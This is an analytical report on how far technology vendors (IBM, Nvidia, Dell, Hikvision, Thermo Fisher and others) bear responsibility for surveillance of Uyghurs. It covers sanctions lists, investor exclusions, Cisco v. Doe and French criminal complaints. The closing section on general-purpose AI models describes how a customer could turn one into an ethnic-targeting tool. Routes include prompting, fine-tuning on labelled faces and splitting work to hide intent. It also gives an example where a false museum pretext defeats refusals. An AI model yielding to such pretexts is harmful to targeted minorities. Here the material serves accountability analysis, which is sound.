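IBM is in a weaker position on the earlier sales. It told AP that it had no record of anyone selling i2 to the Public Security Bureau in Xinjiang and was not aware of any interaction between Landasoft and that bureau. The leaked emails contradict the first statement only if IBM's records would have included its agents' sales. A licensor's books may show a payment from the agent without naming the police bureau that received the software, so IBM's statement about its records could be true even if the sales took place.

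Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation*, a companion to Kang's article, reports that the emails show IBM's agents selling i2 to the Xinjiang police, the Ministry of State Security (China's secret police) and other police units "throughout the 2010s". Because that phrase covers several customers, the sales to Xinjiang may all have come before IBM's 2015 ban. Dated invoices would show whether any came after it. IBM was still promoting i2 elsewhere in China in 2018, when it held a conference about the program in Beijing.

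IBM had also linked its technology to Xinjiang before it owned i2. In a pamphlet for Chinese officials in August 2009, a month after deadly riots there, the company cited the riots and promised to help the government "ensure urban safety and stability". The pamphlet doesn't prove that IBM expected mass detention seven years later, but it makes it hard to argue that IBM could not have guessed what its Chinese police customers wanted.

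When AP asked about a different project, IBM's work with the military contractor Huadi, the company called such dealings "old, stale interactions" and said that any misuse today was outside its control. That is a fair response about today's misuse, but IBM's responsibility for the sales depends on what it knew when it made them, which the response doesn't address.

### Nvidia's chips and Jensen Huang's testimony

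Nvidia has the most remote connection to the ethnic label. Its chips process images for thousands of purposes, and nobody has shown that it wrote or adapted a Uyghur classifier. However, Megvii's alarm ran on Nvidia's Tesla P4, and the Chengmai contract of December 2022 specified Nvidia chips with Hikvision software that had a Uyghur label.

When IPVM published the test report, it wrote that nobody knew whether Nvidia had been aware of the alarm. It also found a deleted Nvidia blog post from September 2017, less than four months before the test, advertising that the Tesla P4 had made Huawei's video management product 22 times faster. The post shows that Nvidia knew its chips were in Huawei's video systems and promoted the fact, but it does not show that Nvidia knew about the alarm, which Huawei's testers described in a confidential document.

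By 2022 Nvidia had much less reason to be surprised. *Jensen Huang's Tech Helped Capture Uyghurs* (Kashgar Times, 2026) links to a November 2020 New York Times report on a supercomputing centre in Ürümqi that contained Nvidia and Intel chips and processed surveillance data. It also links to a letter that the heads of a congressional commission sent to Nvidia after the report. The newsletter campaigns on the Uyghurs' behalf and adds no evidence of its own about the centre, but the letter would show that Nvidia had received a specific warning.

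When asked about the Chengmai contract in 2023, Nvidia said it had no control over the "downstream sale of its products", according to The China Project. Biometric Update also reported that the project could be using recycled chips and that executives were unaware of third parties selling Nvidia chips to China. US rules had blocked Nvidia's sales to Hikvision since October 2019, so the chips had to come from old stock, a reseller or some other indirect source. The model number would help investigators identify the source, because a chip released after October 2019 could not have come from stock that Hikvision bought before the ban. Recycled parts are possible, but would be an odd choice for a government contract.

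Nvidia can no longer claim ignorance about resale. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Huang also maintained that the company had complied with export controls. Both statements can be true, since smugglers may buy from a customer Nvidia sold to legally.

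Two days earlier, Huang had answered questions under oath from two House committees. The committees were mainly investigating how advanced chips reach China, but they also asked about Alibaba, whose cloud service once offered to detect Uyghur faces. According to Reuters' *Jensen Huang left many questions unanswered when lawmakers queried Nvidia CEO* (2026), Huang testified that he would be willing to supply Alibaba even after learning that the chips were potentially helping to identify Uyghurs by their faces. "If it's legal for us to do so, we would do so," he said.

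The committees released the transcript on 4 December with a harsher summary. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) says that Huang would sell to "a company involved in a genocide" if the law allowed it, and that this "shows no concern for human rights". The summary leaves out the word "potentially" and replaces a question about facial recognition with one about genocide. Anyone using Huang's answer as evidence should quote it from the transcript, together with the question.

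Kashgar Times also claimed that Huang denied any personal knowledge of the camps or of forced labour in Xinjiang. Neither Reuters nor the committee's list of key excerpts includes such an answer, so the claim needs checking against the 253-page transcript. Even if Huang said it, his lack of knowledge would not show that the company lacked it, because its lawyers and sales staff would have read the letter from Congress.

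Huang's answer about Alibaba was hypothetical and is not evidence of what Nvidia knew in 2018 or 2022, but it shifts the defence from ignorance to legality. A vendor that pleads ignorance implies that it would act if it knew, whereas Huang said that knowledge would not change the decision so long as the sale was legal. It is reasonable to argue that elected governments, with their intelligence services, should decide who may buy chips. But Kang cites sanctions experts who say that US law often lags behind new technology and has significant loopholes for general-use products. A vendor that treats the law as its only limit therefore accepts responsibility for sales that the law does not yet restrict.

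Nvidia and Intel also worked with China's three largest surveillance companies to add AI functions to cameras, until sanctions ended the partnerships. AP reported that such systems were used across China, including in Xinjiang and Tibet. In 2022 Nvidia posted on the Chinese social network WeChat that two other surveillance firms, Watrix and GEOAI, used its chips to train patrol drones and systems that recognise people by how they walk. Nvidia told AP that those relationships had ended, that it makes no surveillance systems or software, and that it does not work with police in China. It did not address whether it had worked with police there in the past. Joint engineering with a surveillance company is stronger evidence of knowledge than a chip in a reseller's server, although the posts do not show that the drone or gait-recognition work concerned ethnicity.

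### What weakens the defence

The general-purpose defence weakens when a vendor adapts or promotes a product for a particular use. Seagate, a US manufacturer, wrote on WeChat in 2022 that it sold hard drives "tailor made" for AI video systems, which police could use to "control key persons" ("key persons" is the official term for people on police blacklists). Hard drives can store any kind of video, but Seagate had named the police as customers and described what they would do, so it could not claim that it had never considered this use.

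Dell's marketing came closer to mentioning ethnicity. In 2019 it announced on WeChat that it had partnered with the face-recognition company Yitu to sell Chinese police a "military-grade" laptop with "all-race recognition". The phrase could mean that the software recognises faces of all races equally well, or that it sorts people by race. Yitu's involvement makes the second meaning more plausible. According to The China Project, the New York Times named Yitu among the developers of Uyghur recognition in April 2019. Yitu later co-wrote a police standard that classifies skin colour. An investigator would still need the advertisement's Chinese text and exact date, because Dell would have a stronger defence if it had posted the advertisement before the Times report.

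Dell also held an industry summit in Xinjiang's capital in 2019, when the mass detentions were well under way. The Associated Press found that as late as 2022, Dell and VMware sold cloud software and storage to police, or to bodies that supplied them with data, in Tibet and Xinjiang. The date of a sale matters because a supplier bears more responsibility for selling the same storage device once the abuses are widely known. Dell spun off VMware in November 2021, so VMware's later sales are not Dell's, and AP's description of VMware as a "then-subsidiary" doesn't fit 2022.

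Dell replied that it conducts "rigorous due diligence" to ensure that it complies with US export controls. That may well be true, but the reply doesn't address the race-recognition advertisement or explain what Dell had checked about its customers in Xinjiang. A vendor can comply with every export rule while knowing that the police will use its product to persecute people.

Thermo Fisher, a US biotechnology company, sold DNA kits to Chinese police. Until AP contacted it in August 2025, its website described the kits as "designed" for the Chinese population, including "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans". The website also featured a Chinese police researcher who had spoken at a 2016 conference about using Thermo Fisher's kits to identify Uyghur and Manchu populations.

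The company answered that the kits work across "diverse global populations" but cannot "distinguish among specific ethnic groups". The advertisement makes this answer sound more absurd than it is. A forensic kit reads places in the DNA that vary from person to person, and a manufacturer has to choose places that vary enough within a population to tell its members apart. A kit designed for Uyghurs could therefore be one that reliably distinguishes one Uyghur from another. But researchers can compare the results with samples from different groups and estimate which group a person probably comes from. The police researcher's talk suggests that somebody was trying to use the kit this way, even though the kit itself wouldn't report a person's ethnicity.

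AP reported that Thermo Fisher stopped selling in Xinjiang in 2021 and in Tibet in 2024, and that it was still promoting kits to police elsewhere in China in 2025. The withdrawals show that the company could refuse customers by region, so it cannot argue that it had no control over sales. They should also count in its favour for the period after each one. If investigators treated every withdrawal only as an admission of guilt, companies would have a reason to keep selling.

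A vendor that supports its product after a sale stays involved. Landasoft's engineers repaired their software during the detentions, and Hikvision's contract in Moyu runs until 2035. In 2025, maintenance contracts for software and equipment from IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft were still common in Chinese policing, but third parties held many of them. A maintenance notice may name Oracle's database even if Oracle does none of the work, so investigators have to check who signed the contract.

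Cloud hosts have the greatest power to cut off a customer because the software runs on their machines, but they don't necessarily know what it does. Landasoft hoped to use its accounts with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure to offer more cloud services to police. Amazon told AP that Landasoft "consumed very limited cloud services for a brief period" and did not use them for the software in the Xinjiang crackdown. Microsoft said that Landasoft had signed up through a self-service portal, which Microsoft retired in 2021, and that any Landasoft data had been deleted. A host has little reason to look closely at a small account opened online, so these accounts are weak evidence that the host knew what the customer was doing. But deleting the data removes the best means of checking what the customer did, including evidence that might clear the host.

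### Reviews that companies commission

Accused companies often respond by investigating themselves. Such a review can be valuable because companies have records that outsiders can't get, but it can also produce reassuring conclusions that nobody can check.

Pierre-Richard Prosper, the former ambassador who reviewed Hikvision's five police projects in Xinjiang, knew the subject. But Hikvision chose and paid him, and published only the one sentence of his review that cleared the company of intending any abuses. The China Project, citing a recording, reported that Prosper later told Hikvision's business partners that the contracts' targeting of Uyghurs was a "problem", because "the Western world would not accept the targeting of one group". He nevertheless felt "very, very comfortable" with the conclusion.

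The public learned of that reservation only because somebody recorded the speech. Hikvision published the finding that helped it but not the warning, which is the main reason to give the published sentence little weight. IPVM argued that Hikvision must have known about abuses because its statement mentioned them, but a company has to mention an accusation to deny it. The contracts are much better evidence of what Hikvision knew.

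The review could not have settled the most important questions even if Hikvision had published all of it. Prosper's team read contracts and other papers about five projects in Xinjiang. These show what the company agreed to do, but the police have the records of whom officers stopped or detained because of a camera. The review would also miss a Uyghur label in a product that a distributor sold in Hainan. Its conclusion covered Hikvision's intent when it entered the projects, not what the company learned while running them.

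Megvii's 2019 prospectus listed Emmanuel Lagarrigue, the chief innovation officer of the French company Schneider Electric, as a member of its AI ethics committee. Lagarrigue told IPVM that he had never joined. Megvii had approached him in mid-2019, and he declined later that year, before the committee existed. Megvii may have printed his name while waiting for his answer, but it still told investors that an outside executive was helping to supervise its ethics when he was not.

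An internal finding can be honest but narrow, as Microsoft's answer to AP shows. The company said it had found no sign of having "knowingly sold technology" to the armed forces or police for updates to the Golden Shield, China's national police network. That statement doesn't cover other systems or sales through resellers that Microsoft did not know about. Three former Xinjiang government engineers told AP that police and data systems there were running on Microsoft products by 2009, and AP confirmed this from government contracts.

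Company records can also clear a firm, as Megvii's access logs helped to do in the case of the Xinjiang police app. The logs were persuasive because Human Rights Watch had the app and could use it to check what Megvii said. Hikvision could let outsiders check its claims too by publishing Prosper's full report, along with the contracts, the list of documents Prosper's team received and the company's instructions to the team.

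## What sanctions bodies, courts and investors require

A standard of proof is how sure a decision-maker must be before acting against a company. Officials who restrict exports can act on a well-founded suspicion, while a criminal court must be close to certain before it sends a manager to prison. A deleted product page might therefore be enough to justify an export ban but only a small part of a criminal case. The table lists the main forums, roughly from the lowest standard to the highest, and the links each normally needs.

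| Forum | How sure the decision-maker must be | Links normally needed |
|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | No fixed standard, because no court applies them | Harm, and some connection to it |
| Norway's wealth fund | Unacceptable risk that the company contributes to serious abuses | Supply, and signs of what the customer will do |
| US Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe that the company is involved or may become involved | Capability or supply |
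| US civil trial | More likely than not | All five |
| French criminal trial | Convinced of guilt, with any doubt favouring the accused | All five, for the company on trial |

"More likely than not" means a probability above 50%, but US judges usually tell jurors to decide each element of a claim separately. If jurors thought each of the five links was 60% likely, the plaintiff would win, even though the probability of all five being true would be only about 8% if the links were independent. Legal scholars have argued about this for decades. A civil verdict can therefore be weaker evidence that all five links are true than it seems.

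### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They are not binding law, but companies, investors and campaigners use them more than any other account of what a business owes the people it harms.

Under the principles, a company causes harm if its own actions bring it about, and contributes to harm if it helps or encourages someone else to do it. If a police force used the Uyghur alarm that Huawei tested, Megvii would probably have contributed, because it wrote the alarm. A company is directly linked to harm if its product plays a part through a business relationship but the company did not help bring the harm about. A maker of ordinary servers whose reseller supplied the police might be in this position.

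A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop doing so and help compensate the victims. A company that is only linked to harm should use its influence over the customer or reseller and consider ending the relationship, but does not have to pay for a remedy. Vendors therefore have good reason to describe themselves as only linked. Hikvision's phrase "product supplier" implies this, although "contributing" describes its role in Moyu much better.

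A company's responsibility can also change. In 2017 the UN human rights office advised that a bank that learns of harm linked to its lending, and over time takes no reasonable steps, may come to contribute to that harm. The same reasoning would apply to a chip maker, so the congressional letter to Nvidia matters even though the chips were general-purpose products.

In practice, companies mostly classify themselves. Governments that follow the guidelines for multinational companies from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, run contact points that accept complaints using the same three categories. A complaint must be "material and substantiated", which is a low standard, but the contact points mainly offer mediation and cannot fine anyone. China does not take part, so a complaint about a Chinese vendor would normally have to concern its business in a country that does.

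### Investors

Investors can sell a company's shares without proving anything, but Norway's government pension fund, one of the world's largest investors, follows published rules. Norges Bank, the central bank, may exclude a company if there is an unacceptable risk that it contributes to serious or systematic human rights violations. An independent Council on Ethics studies the company, writes to it and publishes its advice.

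In December 2022 Norges Bank excluded Cognyte, an Israeli maker of surveillance software, on this ground. Because the rule is about future risk, the council did not have to trace a particular arrest to a particular licence, and past sales to abusive governments count as evidence of what the company may do next. The case concerned the surveillance of individuals, not ethnicity classifiers, but a vendor of Uyghur alarms would face the same test. Exclusions also depend on politics. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the rules, partly because of concern that the fund might have to sell its shares in large US technology companies.

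A government can also make the decision for investors. In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from buying shares in SenseTime. It cited software that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs, and wrote that the company's patent applications had highlighted its "ability" to identify Uyghurs with beards, sunglasses and masks. The Treasury's description closely matches the sample searches in SenseTime's July 2019 filing, but a patent application can't establish that the company had this ability. SenseTime called the accusations unfounded. It postponed its share sale in Hong Kong, then completed it before the end of the month without American buyers.

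### The Entity List

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Entity List. Officials may add an organisation if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or that it poses a "significant risk" of doing so. American police also need "specific and articulable facts" to briefly stop someone in the street, so the phrase describes well-founded suspicion, not proof.

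US officials can add a company to the Entity List without showing that it knew what its customers were doing or that anyone suffered. In March 2023 they listed three units of the Chinese genomics group BGI. The Federal Register notice *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) cites a "significant risk" that the genetic data the units gathered would help the Chinese government monitor people.

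A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which organisations are on the list. It adds an organisation by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so any one department can block a removal.

Commerce had maintained since 2012 that human rights abuses could justify a listing, but first acted on this in October 2019. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the committee added 28 organisations at once. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, and the other eight were the companies Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu, iFlytek, Meiya Pico and Yixin. The committee found that the police bodies were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy and that the companies were "enabling" them.

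The committee gave the same reason for all 28, that they had been "implicated" in abuses during China's campaign of repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance in Xinjiang. It did not explain what each company had done, and it made no distinction between Hikvision, which had agreed to run police systems in the region, and iFlytek, which is best known for voice recognition. For all 28, officials would presume against granting an export licence for most goods.

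Some investigations appeared before the listing, but the ones people now cite most came later. The New York Times reported on police screening for Uyghurs in April 2019, and Human Rights Watch published its study of the Xinjiang police app in May. IPVM publicised Hikvision's Uyghur-recognition camera a month after the listing, and the Huawei–Megvii test report more than a year after. The listing therefore cannot have relied on these IPVM reports, although officials may have had similar information of their own.

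Megvii's case shows the problem with not giving reasons for each company. Human Rights Watch wrongly linked Megvii's software to the police app, then corrected the mistake before October. The committee may have relied on better evidence, such as the reporting on Uyghur recognition, but neither Megvii nor anyone else can check this from its notice.

### Tiandy and Uniview

The committee listed Tiandy on 16 December 2022. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, had argued for the listing fifteen days earlier in *Targeting Tiandy* (2022). In the accompanying press release, FDD (2022) claimed that Chinese officials used Tiandy's products to "track and torture" Uyghurs, and that the company had reportedly sold surveillance technology to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. IPVM had also put pressure on the company, according to Biometric Update's *US blacklists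 Tiandy Technologies as Intel washes its hands*.

The departments had probably begun work on the listing before the memo appeared, since two weeks is very little time for several of them to agree. The official reasons were also more limited than FDD's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) repeated the committee's 2019 wording about surveillance in Xinjiang, did not mention torture, and added that Tiandy had enabled the Revolutionary Guard to obtain American goods. The Iranian allegation might have been enough on its own, so the listing is weak evidence that officials had independently confirmed Tiandy's Uyghur label. Researchers can also miss the listing because it is under the name "Tianjin Tiandi Weiye Technologies".

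The US Commerce Department added Uniview to its Entity List in December 2024, more than three years after IPVM reported that the company had helped write a police standard with an ethnicity field. The End-User Review Committee wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that Uniview "enables human rights violations", including high-technology surveillance of the general population, Uyghurs and other minorities. Unlike an earlier listing of surveillance companies, the notice gave a one-sentence reason for each company.

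Uniview replied that the decision had no factual basis and that no US agency had ever involved it in an investigation or collected evidence from it, according to Yicai Global's *US Decision to Blacklist Uniview Is Groundless, Chinese Video Surveillance Firm Says*. The claim about procedure may well be true, because the committee can list a company from public documents and intelligence without contacting it. But it doesn't answer the allegation, which Uniview could do by explaining why its software kit had an ethnicity field that listed only Uyghurs.

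### Challenging a listing

Changji Esquel, a textile company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, tested how much evidence a listing needs. The committee had listed it in July 2020 for using forced labour, which the company denies. Its lawyers argued that Congress had allowed listings only for threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, and that the committee had offered no "specific and articulable facts".

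The company lost in both courts. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the Commerce Department could list companies to protect human rights, because Congress had named this as a purpose of export controls. The court refused to examine the facts, seeing "no occasion to flyspeck an order's factual findings or explanation." Congress had exempted these decisions from the ordinary law on reviewing government agencies, so the judges could step in only if officials had plainly broken a clear command in the statute.

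The ruling decided only whether the company deserved an early court order, but it leaves little room for a later challenge on the evidence. Negotiation may work better. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2021), Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that the committee had voted in July 2021 to remove the company on certain conditions. A year later, it was still on the list. Thompson Hine's *BIS Amends EAR to Explicitly Include Protection of Human Rights* (2023) reports that in March 2023 the bureau added the protection of human rights to its listing criteria and cited the appeals ruling.

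The government sometimes loses when judges can examine its evidence. In early 2021 the Defense Department put the phone maker Xiaomi on a different list, that of Chinese military companies. It relied on a state award to Xiaomi's chief executive and on the company's plan to invest in 5G and artificial intelligence. Steptoe's *OFAC FAQs Confirm the Suspension of the Restrictions on Xiaomi's Securities* reports that a federal court thought "reasonable minds would be hard-pressed" to find this adequate, since every large electronics company invests in both. The committee's published reason for listing Megvii was no more detailed, but in Xiaomi's case a judge could examine the evidence behind the listing.

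An Entity List entry is poor corroboration. It shows that officials thought they had reasonable cause, but no outsider has tested their evidence, which may come from the same news reports investigators already have.

### The forced-labour import list

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 created a separate list of companies whose goods US Customs presumes involve forced labour and blocks from import. Courts can review listing decisions, and their rulings show that getting off such a list is much harder for a company than being put on it.

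The government's task force added Camel Group, a Chinese battery maker, to the list in August 2023. It relied on a report by Sheffield Hallam University and a 2017 post on a Xinjiang county's WeChat page, which named Camel among companies receiving transferred workers. The report cited the same post, so the evidence came largely from one source. Camel responded with affidavits and employee lists, but the task force refused to remove it.

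In *Camel Group Co., Ltd. v. United States* (2026), Judge Lisa Wang of the U.S. Court of International Trade held that a company seeking removal must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it does not meet the criteria, meaning that this is highly probable. To add a company, the government needs only reasonable cause. In 2024, the same court rejected the printer company Ninestar's argument for a higher standard. Wang sent Camel's case back because the task force had been unclear about the standard it had applied.

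Camel also complained that somebody who had produced the evidence against it was now advising the department on Camel's request. Wang called this speculation and presumed that officials act in good faith. Hiring an expert on Xinjiang may be proper, but an investigator's mistake is very harmful under these rules because officials can list a company based on it, and the company must then disprove it to a standard that the investigator never had to meet.

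The government has begun adding companies to the list over claims linked to surveillance. *US bans imports from Chinese genomics companies over forced labour concerns* (2026) reports that on 28 October 2026 it added BGI Genomics, MGI Tech and BGI Group over claims that they had collected genetic material used to track persecuted minorities in Xinjiang. The act's criteria concern forced labour, transferred workers and materials from the region, and do not mention surveillance. If BGI sues, it will probably ask which criterion covers genetic data.

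### *Cisco v. Doe*

Sanctions do not compensate victims, who have to sue for damages. In June 2026, the plaintiffs lost the most important US lawsuit against a supplier of surveillance technology. They were followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government outlawed in 1999, and relatives of followers. Falun Gong is not an ethnic group, but Uyghurs would have needed the same legal claim to sue a supplier.

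The plaintiffs sued Cisco, a US maker of network equipment, and two of its executives in 2011. Justice Sonia Sotomayor summarised their allegations in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). They alleged that Chinese officials wanted a system to track Falun Gong members online but lacked the expertise to build it. They said Cisco competed for the work and promised in marketing material to tailor its technology to the *douzheng*, or violent struggle, against the movement. After Cisco won contracts for the Golden Shield, the national police network, its engineers in California allegedly designed software that recognised Falun Gong followers from their internet activity. The plaintiffs alleged that officials then used the stored information, including details about relatives, to force detainees to renounce their beliefs.

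The allegations, which Cisco has denied, would cover all five links if true: the system could single out the group, Cisco knew why the customer wanted it and supplied it, and officials used it on the plaintiffs. Few published investigations have come as close to covering all five.

A trial judge dismissed the case against Cisco in 2014. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived most of it. The court held that a company could be liable for aiding and abetting if its help had a substantial effect on the abuses and it knew it was helping. The plaintiffs did not have to show that Cisco wanted anyone tortured. The judges found that the alleged marketing promises, custom design and continuing support were enough for the case to proceed. This was the most favourable standard victims had obtained against a surveillance supplier, because a vendor could not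 escape liability by arguing that it only wanted to make money.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision on 23 June 2026. Two statutes were at issue, and the justices divided differently on each.

The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in federal court over wrongs that violate international law. Six justices voted to end nearly all such claims. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for them that the statute only gives courts the power to hear cases and does not create a right to sue. In 2004 the Court had left judges a narrow power to recognise new rights to sue. Barrett concluded that they could never properly use it, because suits about abuses abroad always affect foreign policy and only Congress should create such rights. She preserved three kinds of claim that lawyers recognised in the 18th century, which concern piracy, ambassadors and safe conducts. Because there was no right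 to sue over the abuses themselves, there could be no right to sue anyone for aiding them.

The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 does contain a right to sue an individual who "subjects" another person to torture. The Court held, eight to one, that this right does not extend to suing people who aid a torturer. Barrett reasoned that Congress mentions aiding and abetting when it wants to include it, and that "subjects" implies a more direct connection. Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, who dissented on the older statute, agreed with this result but not with all of the reasoning.

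The case never reached the exchange of evidence, so the justices had to assume that the allegations were true. The ruling therefore neither clears Cisco nor confirms anything about the Golden Shield. If the case had continued, the plaintiffs could have demanded the company's emails and design documents, so the decision also removes a possible source of evidence.

Sotomayor accused the majority of overruling the 2004 decision without admitting it. She pointed out that Cisco had not disputed that international law forbids both these abuses and aiding them. She thought the case would hardly damage relations with China, because Congress and several administrations had already condemned the persecution of Falun Gong and China had not objected to the suit. On torture, she gave the example of an informant who supplies details about a victim so that someone else can tailor the torture, and it is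 hard to see why that informant has not helped to subject the victim to it.

The justices' disagreement over the older statute is about who should decide whether a lawsuit harms foreign relations. Sotomayor would let judges decide case by case, while Barrett thought they should not decide at all. Sotomayor's facts about Falun Gong are persuasive, but the US government had supported Cisco in court, so a judge following her approach would have had to overrule the executive on its own foreign policy. Barrett's position on the torture statute is stronger, and it persuaded two of the three justices who had opposed her on the older one.

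### What remains in US courts

The ruling makes little difference to Chinese vendors, because the Court held in 2018 that plaintiffs could not use the Alien Tort Statute against foreign companies. It mainly benefits American suppliers such as IBM and Nvidia. It also weakens victims' bargaining position. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* predicts fewer of the multimillion-dollar settlements that companies used to pay to end these cases.

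Congress could create the missing right to sue, and Barrett invited the political branches to provide redress if they wished. Until then, victims can bring ordinary injury claims under state or foreign law. Indonesian villagers brought such claims against Exxon Mobil over abuses by soldiers guarding its gas plant, and the company settled in 2023, more than two decades after they sued. These claims face filing deadlines and disputes about which country's law applies. Victims would also have to show a causal connection between the product and the injury, which is usually the weakest part of the case.

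Victims of forced labour can sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that they knew or should have known used it. Showing that a vendor should have known is easier than proving it did know, but selling cameras to a police force is very different from taking part in a forced-labour venture. An individual who orders torture can still be sued under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, but a software vendor is unlikely to have done that.

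### Criminal complaints in France and Spain

European prosecutors do not depend on a right to sue under American law. In April 2025 the World Uyghur Congress, a Munich-based umbrella group of exile organisations, filed a criminal complaint in Paris over Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua. The prosecutor's office declined it for lack of jurisdiction.

In September 2025 the World Uyghur Congress filed a second complaint in France, which included a civil claim. Freedom of Belief's *World Uyghur Congress Files Second Complaint in France* reprints its announcement. The complaint names the companies' French subsidiaries and accuses them of complicity in forced labour, human trafficking, crimes against humanity and genocide, citing the cameras and tests described in earlier investigations. If convicted, the companies could be fined up to €15 million and have property confiscated, and the individuals responsible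 could be imprisoned for life.

This kind of complaint takes the case past a reluctant prosecutor to an investigating judge, who must normally look into it. But the judge can refuse if French courts have no jurisdiction, which was the obstacle the first time. The congress therefore slightly overstates the effect when it says the complaint obliges the court to open an investigation. No decision on the second complaint appears to be public.

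An earlier French case shows that the procedure can work. In 2011 two human rights groups filed a complaint with a civil claim against Amesys, a French company that had sold internet surveillance technology to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. Prosecutors opposed an investigation, but a judge opened one, and in 2021 judges charged the company with complicity in torture. Charging a company in France requires only serious or consistent signs that it took part in the crime.

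French law on what an accomplice must know also favours the complainants. In a 2021 ruling about the cement maker Lafarge, which allegedly paid armed groups in Syria, France's highest criminal court held that a company can be complicit in crimes against humanity without sharing the perpetrators' aims, if it knows that they are committing or will commit such crimes and makes the crimes easier. A vendor that sold a Uyghur alarm for profit could meet that test if investigators proved that it knew about the persecution.

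It is hard to establish which company in a corporate group did what. Amesys was a French company that had sold the system itself. Hikvision's French subsidiary sells cameras in France, but the published evidence about Moyu, Chengmai and the 2019 camera page concerns the parent company and its Chinese subsidiaries. The same is true of Huawei's test report, although IPVM found it on the company's European website. French courts have clear authority over a French subsidiary, but the complainants need evidence that the subsidiary helped the police in Xinjiang, not just that it profited from a shared brand.

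To prove complicity in genocide, a prosecutor must first prove that somebody intended to destroy the Uyghurs, at least in part, as a group. In 2022 the UN human rights office reported possible crimes against humanity but did not allege genocide, so a charge of crimes against humanity would start with more support.

The congress also filed a complaint in Spain, and its outcome does not appear to be public either. Since 2014, Spanish courts have been able to try crimes against humanity committed abroad mainly when the accused is Spanish or lives in Spain. The complaint is therefore likely to raise the same problem of linking a local subsidiary to events in Xinjiang.

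An investigating judge in Paris could search the subsidiaries' offices and seize their emails, which no journalist or sanctions committee can do. Those emails might show whether staff in France knew about the Uyghur functions, or helped to develop or sell them. Without evidence of that kind, the case would probably fail on the question of supply, however strong the evidence against the parent companies.

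## What this means for developers of general-purpose AI models

The surveillance vendors described so far mostly sold products with fixed functions. Hikvision's camera came with the ability to label a face as Uyghur, so investigators could find that function on a product page and then look for customers. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has no page listing a function like this. The same model drafts letters, writes software and describes photographs, and a police officer who wants it to help track Uyghurs has to set it up for that. The best evidence is therefore often a record of what the customer did, which outsiders rarely see.

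### How a customer turns a general model into a targeting tool

The simplest way to use a general-purpose model for ethnic targeting is to type an instruction, or prompt. An officer could upload a photograph to a model that accepts images and ask whether the person is Uyghur. Developers can train a model to refuse such questions, but if it answers, the officer has an ethnicity classifier for the price of a subscription, and the conversation may be the only record of it.

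A customer can also fine-tune a model by training it further on the customer's own examples. After training on several thousand faces labelled "Uyghur" and "other", a model could apply those labels to new faces. If the customer does this on the developer's computers, the developer receives the training file. Like Dahua's SDK, the file would contain a Uyghur label, but the customer would have written the label.

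Ethnic targeting is harder for a developer to detect when it happens in software outside the model. A police bureau that wants to follow Uyghur travellers could have the model turn untidy booking records into tables of names, dates and stations, while a separate program on the bureau's own computers compares the names with a police list. The developer would receive millions of harmless-looking bookings and might never see the word "Uyghur". The bureau could also have the model write that program, then run it without the model.

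Because customers can adapt almost any advanced model in these ways, capability is easy to prove and doesn't reveal much about the developer. Investigators learn more from how much work the customer had to do. A model that labels faces by ethnicity on request leaves the customer almost nothing to do, while a developer whose model refuses until someone retrains it has at least made this use harder.

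### Records for each of the five links

With a hosted model, customers send their requests to computers that the developer or its cloud partner runs, so the host can log them and have evidence of how the model was used. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the model's parameters and anyone can run it privately, so whoever runs it has any such evidence.

| Link | Useful records | Who has them for a hosted model | Who has them for an open-weight model |
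|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Evaluation reports, refusal tests | Developer, and outsiders who test the service | Developer, and anyone who tests a copy |
| Knowledge | Safety alerts, staff reviews, sales emails, outside warnings | Developer | Developer, mostly for outside warnings |
| Supply | Contracts, payments, account details, fine-tuning jobs | Developer or reseller | Deployer or its integrator |
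| Deployment | Usage logs | Developer, and deployer for any added software | Deployer |
| Harm | Police files, testimony | Deployer and victims | Deployer and victims |

An evaluation report records the developer's tests of a model. To measure capability, testers could submit photographs of volunteers whose ethnicity they know, then count how often the model refuses, answers and is right. Suppose the model refuses 196 of 200 direct requests but only 70 of 200 when the tester claims to be cataloguing portraits for a museum. The developer would know that a simple lie often defeats the safeguard. If it released the model anyway, the report would be evidence that it knew about this weakness.

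Customer files contain the name, country, payment details and stated purpose of whoever opened the account. The record of a fine-tuning job adds the date, the original model and the training file, which together come close to proving what the customer wanted. That record may survive even if the developer deletes the training file.

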